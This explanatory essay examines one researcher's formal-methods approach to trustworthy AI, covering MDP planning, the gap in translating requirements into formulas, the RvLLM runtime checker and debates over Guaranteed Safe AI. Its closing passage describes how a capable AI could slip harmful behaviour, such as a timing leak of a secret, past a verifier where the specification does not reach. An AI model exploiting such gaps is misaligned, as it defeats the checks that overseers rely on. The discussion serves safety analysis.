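- **Second serve:** hard wins 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of points, and safe wins 0.95 × 0.55 = 52.25%. Safe is better.
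- **First serve:** hard wins 45% outright and leaves a second serve 40% of the time, so it wins 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.5225 = 65.9%. Safe wins only 54.9%. Hard is better.

Adding a state for each score gives the chance of winning the whole game, which is about 84% with this strategy and 79% for a player who always hits hard. Tennis players already know that this strategy is better, but the same calculation works on models with far more states, which could include where both players are standing and what the last shot was.

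The answer is optimal for the probabilities given to the model. If the hard serve landed in 70% of the time, it would be the better second serve as well. A rate of 60% estimated from a hundred recorded serves has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the advice could easily be wrong. An MDP also represents the opponent's behaviour with fixed probabilities, but a real opponent who expects a safe second serve will step forward and attack it. Handling that properly requires a model in which both players choose their actions.

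The language model's role in this part is less clear. The model could write the MDP from a coach's description, but PAT-Agent does not do this yet, since Zuo and colleagues list probabilistic models as future work.

Dong gives little public evidence in his talks that language models are weak planners. In the University of Hong Kong abstract, he cites "ICLR 2025, AAAI 2026" without titles or authors, which is too little to identify either paper or the models it tested. Papers for those conferences were due in 2024 and 2025, so they can't show how the models of late 2026 perform. A useful test would give a current language model the same planning problems with and without a solver and compare the strategies. The solver would still be useful even if the language model scored perfectly without it, because the solver can prove that no better strategy exists in the formal model of the problem.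 A current language model might also write and run its own MDP solver, which would make it hard to say whether the language model or the formal method had done the planning.

Both Hong Kong biographies add "(beating the world's best)" to their mention of Dong's pre-match tennis analysis, but name no player, match or date. Even a documented win would be weak evidence that the analysis helps, because good players sometimes beat the world's best without any analysis. To show that the models help, Dong would need to record their advice before a series of matches and compare the results with what the players' rankings or the betting odds predicted.

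## What do these proofs leave open, and where does he stand in the AI safety debate?

Everything Dong's tools prove depends on a formal description that a person or a language model has to write first, just as the tennis advice is only as good as the serve statistics behind it. A proof can succeed even when that description leaves out something that matters.

### The translation gap

Zhang and colleagues give an example in their 2024 roadmap, *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*. A group wants to find a day for a meeting, and a language model turns their availability into a formula for an SMT solver. Its first formula leaves out the days when people are unavailable.

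For example, suppose Ann can meet on Monday or Tuesday, and Ben only on Tuesday. The formula lists the days each person is free, but it doesn't state that Ben is unavailable on Monday. When the solver looks for a day that suits both, it may treat Ben as free on Monday and answer "Monday", which satisfies the formula even though Ben can't meet that day.

This example is a problem for the argument in *Position* that missing facts should count as unknown rather than false. The solver treats Ben's Monday as unknown and gets the meeting wrong, while an old expert system would have treated him as busy and got it right. Neither convention works everywhere. People who say "I can do Tuesday" usually mean that they can't do the other days, and the translator has to account for this.

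The draft of *Position* proposes three remedies for bad translations. The first is a debate in which some language models write the formula and others criticise it. A critic may well notice that Ben's Monday is missing, but models trained on similar text can also overlook the same thing. The second is to generate tests. If Ann can do only Monday and Ben only Tuesday, there is no common day, so a formula that still produces one must be wrong. This test would catch the bug, provided somebody thinks of it and knows the right answer. The third is self-correction, in which the model revises its formula in response to solver errors, failed tests or criticism. This works well for invalid syntax, but the Monday formula is valid, so the solver reports no error.

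All three make a wrong specification less likely, but none can prove that a specification is right, because such a proof would need a formal statement of what the user wanted, which is what the translator was supposed to produce. Eventually a person has to check the formula, or what follows from it, and agree that it is what they meant.

Translation has improved since the roadmap. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 turned plans written in English into formal models, which a model checker then compared with the expected behaviour. It scored 96.3% on F1, which combines the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that are reported. That is a good score, but it comes from testing, and formal methods are supposed to provide stronger evidence than testing does.

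The draft nevertheless says that its full pipeline will end in a "verified action that meets the original user requirements". A language model formalises the requirements, and a model checker, a theorem prover, SMT solvers, a testing module and a monitor can then establish that the action meets the *formalised* requirements. In the example above, the verified action would be to book a room for Monday.

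### Why not verify the language model itself?

In the draft, Dong and co-authors give three reasons why a language model is hard to verify. It can answer the same question differently each time, the space of possible inputs is too large to search, and nobody has a formal specification of good behaviour in ordinary language.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look. An engineer can hold the randomness constant, or prove something about the probability of each answer. And a proof doesn't have to check each input separately, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The square-root program in the group's own work takes infinitely many inputs, and the prover covers them all because the program has a simple structure.

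A language model has no such structure. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", since even a small model has a few billion of them. He adds that a verifier can't simplify the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, because it would then be verifying a different system. Verifiers exist for smaller neural networks, but Dong and his co-authors point out that most are for classifiers and general properties such as robustness, meaning that a slightly altered input gets the same answer.

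Not everyone in formal methods agrees that the larger models are out of reach of verification. In *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) says that his frameworks can certify properties of language models, including whether they generate secure code and how likely a conversation is to go catastrophically wrong. Such a certificate can be statistical. For instance, if 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a defined set produce no harmful answer, one can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers for that set is below about 0.1%. This approach avoids the first two obstacles, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. The third obstacle remains, because somebody still has to define a harmful answer.

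### Checking answers as they come

Dong and co-authors' own alternative is runtime verification, which means checking a system's actual outputs against formal properties while it runs. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, describe a tool for this, and Dong is the last of the four authors. Experts write "if... then" rules in a small language called ESL and describe each term in plain English. Singapore's ban on chewing gum on the railway becomes:

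InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

RvLLM then works in four stages:

1. **Interpretation.** A language model, called the perception agent, reads the text and marks each statement as true, false or unknown. In one story Alex chews gum on a train and it flies onto a stranger's shirt. Both people are on the railway and Alex is chewing gum, but whether the stranger is chewing any is unknown.
2. **Normalisation.** The software splits complicated rules into simple ones with a single conclusion each. "A or B implies C and D" becomes four rules: A implies C, A implies D, B implies C and B implies D.
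3. **Forward chaining.** Whenever all the conditions of a rule are true, the software adds its conclusion. The gum rule yields "Alex is not chewing gum", which contradicts the story, so RvLLM reports a violation.
4. **Questioning.** If the software has derived something new, it asks the language model whether this is true, and reports an inconsistency if the model disagrees.

The last stage matters most in the paper's example about numbers. Suppose a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. Under one rule, multiplying both sides by a positive number keeps the order, so 151.2 should also be greater than 152. RvLLM queries the model about this second comparison, the model rejects it, and its two answers conflict. The method is clever because the checker doesn't need to be able to compare numbers. But it catches only contradictions, so a model that made the same mistake both times would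 pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM on three tasks. The first was to spot breaches of Singapore's railway regulations in 304 short scenes, 280 of which contained one. A research scientist took three days to put 31 of the 53 regulations into ESL. These are the results for four of the 13 models:

| Model | Breaches found, alone | Breaches found, with RvLLM | Safe scenes cleared, alone | Safe scenes cleared, with RvLLM |
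|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |

The improvement is large, but the scoring favours RvLLM. A breach counts as found if either the model or RvLLM reports it, so adding RvLLM can never lower that score. The perception agent was also the same model reading the scene again with the relevant rules spelled out, so some of the gain may come from the second reading rather than the logic. A fairer comparison would be with the same model asked twice, with the 31 regulations in its prompt. The false alarms are hard to judge because there were only about two dozen safe scenes, and Gemini's drop amounts to four scenes.

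The second task was to compare decimals, with 100 questions for each model. When RvLLM used the smallest Qwen model to interpret the questions, it failed on all of them. With the other 12 models combined, it caught 118 wrong answers, missed four and raised 14 false alarms. This is a decent test of the mechanism, but in practice a calculator could do the comparisons.

The third task is the most informative about the translation gap. Twelve models solved 40 inequalities from A-level mathematics papers and produced 144 wrong solutions in total. The group's three specifications covered 61 of these errors. RvLLM caught 45 of the errors with DeepSeek-V3 as the perception agent and 23 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rules and the logic were identical in both runs, so changing the translator alone roughly halved the detections. The group examined only wrong solutions, so the test doesn't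 measure how often RvLLM would flag a correct one.

RvLLM is thus less rigorous than the word "verification" suggests. Forward chaining is sound, but it starts from facts that a language model has extracted from a text, and any of those may be wrong. RvLLM is probably best treated as a good way to flag possible errors. The paper acknowledges that ESL cannot yet express more complicated rules, and lists new operators and other ways of reasoning as planned additions.

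### A more ambitious version of the same idea

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework for AI safety called Guaranteed Safe AI. As one co-author summarises it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a powerful AI system's outputs would have to pass a check before they could affect the world. The check would use a world model to predict an output's effects, a safety specification to state which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to confirm that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

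PAT-Agent has counterparts to all three in its model of the car, the user's properties and the model checker PAT. Dong's tools mostly analyse programs and designs, whose rules people have chosen, but Guaranteed Safe AI also needs models of things nobody designed, such as weather, cells and crowds.

The two programmes also use monitoring differently. In Guaranteed Safe AI, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if they diverge. RvLLM compares an answer with an expert's rules. It would not detect that the rules were out of date, because it has no separate source of information about the world.

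### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself or about a faulty transistor. According to an analysis he cites, computing and software faults make up about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect verification would leave the other 80%.

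The framework's co-author replies that a model can be inexact and still support a guarantee, if it errs on the safe side. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. It allows everything the real system can do, so if nothing it allows is dangerous, nothing the real system does is dangerous either. For example, if a train takes between 200 and 400 metres to stop, an engineer can prove that it will stop in time if it brakes 500 metres before a signal, even without knowing the exact stopping distance.

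The logic of this answer is good, but "everything" is a hard condition to meet. If wet leaves stretch the stopping distance to 600 metres, the train still passes the signal even though the proof is valid. Widening the range to cover every conceivable rail would make the guarantee safer, but eventually the engineer could no longer prove that the train is safe to run at all. Whether there is a useful range in between depends on the system and has to be established by measurement. There plainly is one for trains, but it's much less clear that there is one for people. A commenter on the reply asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which matters if the danger is an AI system that manipulates its users.

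Dickson also objects to promises of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe answers that the framework makes no such promise, since a safety specification can contain probabilities, for example that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. This addresses the objection about certainty, but the 1% still depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Hatfield-Dodds likewise argues that the framework moves the problem, because its users must now be convinced that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

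### Can anyone specify harm?

Even a perfect model of the world would not settle which outcomes to forbid. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A real photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a rule against false images would miss it, and a rule against misleading ones would need a definition of "misleading". He also gives the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people, he says, would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

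A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals he criticises were often narrower than this. One was for DNA machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. An engineer can specify that requirement because it refers to a list of pathogens. The list won't include a virus that nobody has thought of, but the guarantee would still be worth having.

Dong's approach works best within this narrower scope. A person can read and approve rules such as "the key is never locked in an empty car" and "nobody chews gum on the railway." Problems arise when a precise rule stands in for a vague aim. A chatbot might satisfy every rule on a list and still give terrible advice, and a certificate could then do harm by discouraging further scrutiny.

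### Do proofs make people trust a system?

In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi doubts that technical correctness produces public trust. She warns of "certification theater", where a system is certified but the people it affects don't understand what the certificate covers. She also argues that trust changes with experience while a proof stays fixed, and that it is hard to determine with existing methods who is responsible when several systems cause an outcome together. She proposes involving the people affected in deciding what to verify.

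Her objection bears on the word "trusted" in Dong's talk titles. A proof can make a system more deserving of trust without persuading anyone to trust it, and advertising can increase trust in a system without improving it. The plain-English descriptions in ESL go a little way toward addressing her objection, because a railway manager could read the rules and disagree with them. But in the RvLLM experiment, a researcher working alone interpreted the law.

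Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is more hopeful in her abstract for ISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* (2026). She thinks formal methods could build trust in AI as they have in other computing. But researchers would first have to extend them to properties such as fairness and to new objects such as learned models and the data behind them. Her position is close to Dong's, but she puts more emphasis on what is still missing.

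### What changes when AI writes the proofs

In 2026, AI systems can write long proofs that a computer checks. This helps Dong's case in one respect, since *Position* looked to language models to reduce the expert labour that formal methods require. David Dill of Stanford University, who has worked on verification since 1983, writes in his ISoLA abstract that coding agents can now act like a team of experts and apply the full range of methods much faster than a person. He finds it harder to get them to work systematically and show good judgement.

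But Dill also lists the need to define "correctness" as one of the huge problems of the field, and making proofs easier to produce does not solve it. Mathematics makes this problem look smaller than it is for software. A famous conjecture usually has a short statement that thousands of experts have read, so once a checker accepts a proof, there is little doubt about what has been proved. The specification of a hospital's software may run to hundreds of pages that a handful of people wrote last year. An AI system could prove that the software meets this specification without anyone knowing whether the specification is right.

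Proofs that are easy to produce can indirectly help designers check a specification. A designer could ask an agent for dozens of simple consequences of the specification and check whether each is intended. "This formula allows a meeting on Monday" is much easier for Ben to reject than the formula itself. The designer would still have to judge the consequences, and could miss the one that mattered. As proofs get easier to produce, checking their consequences is likely to become the part of the work that takes the most effort.

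### The "Player Era", and what Dong has left unsaid

Dong ended his University of Hong Kong lecture on 10 February 2026 with his vision of a "Player Era" (HKU CDS, *Reasoning Beyond LLM*, 2026). Once artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most intellectual work as well as people, humanity would take on four connected roles: the Player, the Explorer, the Co-Creator and the Gate-Keeper. Dong calls these the pillars of "a civilization redesigned for meaning, creativity, and responsibility".

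The abstract doesn't define the roles. "Gate-Keeper" suggests somebody who decides what AI may do, which would fit Dong's career building verification tools, but it could equally mean a guardian of culture or standards. The abstract also starts after the point that worries most people in AI safety, without explaining how society would reach the Player Era safely.

It also doesn't mention deceptive models, loss of human control, regulation or a pause in AI development, and his views on these can't be inferred from his tools. Max Tegmark, another advocate of proof, says in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Valuing proofs doesn't commit someone to supporting that law, and a supporter might still doubt that anyone could comply with it.

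The tools have some bearing on deception, whatever Dong thinks about it. A sound checker doesn't rely on the honesty of whoever wrote the program, so a model trying to insert a bug would still have to get it past the prover. The framework's critics worry, however, that a very capable system could hide harmful effects in output that passes verification. It could do this wherever the specification doesn't cover the program's behavior. For example, a program might always return the correct square root but leak a secret through how long it takes to answer, and a proof about the answer alone would not reveal the leak.
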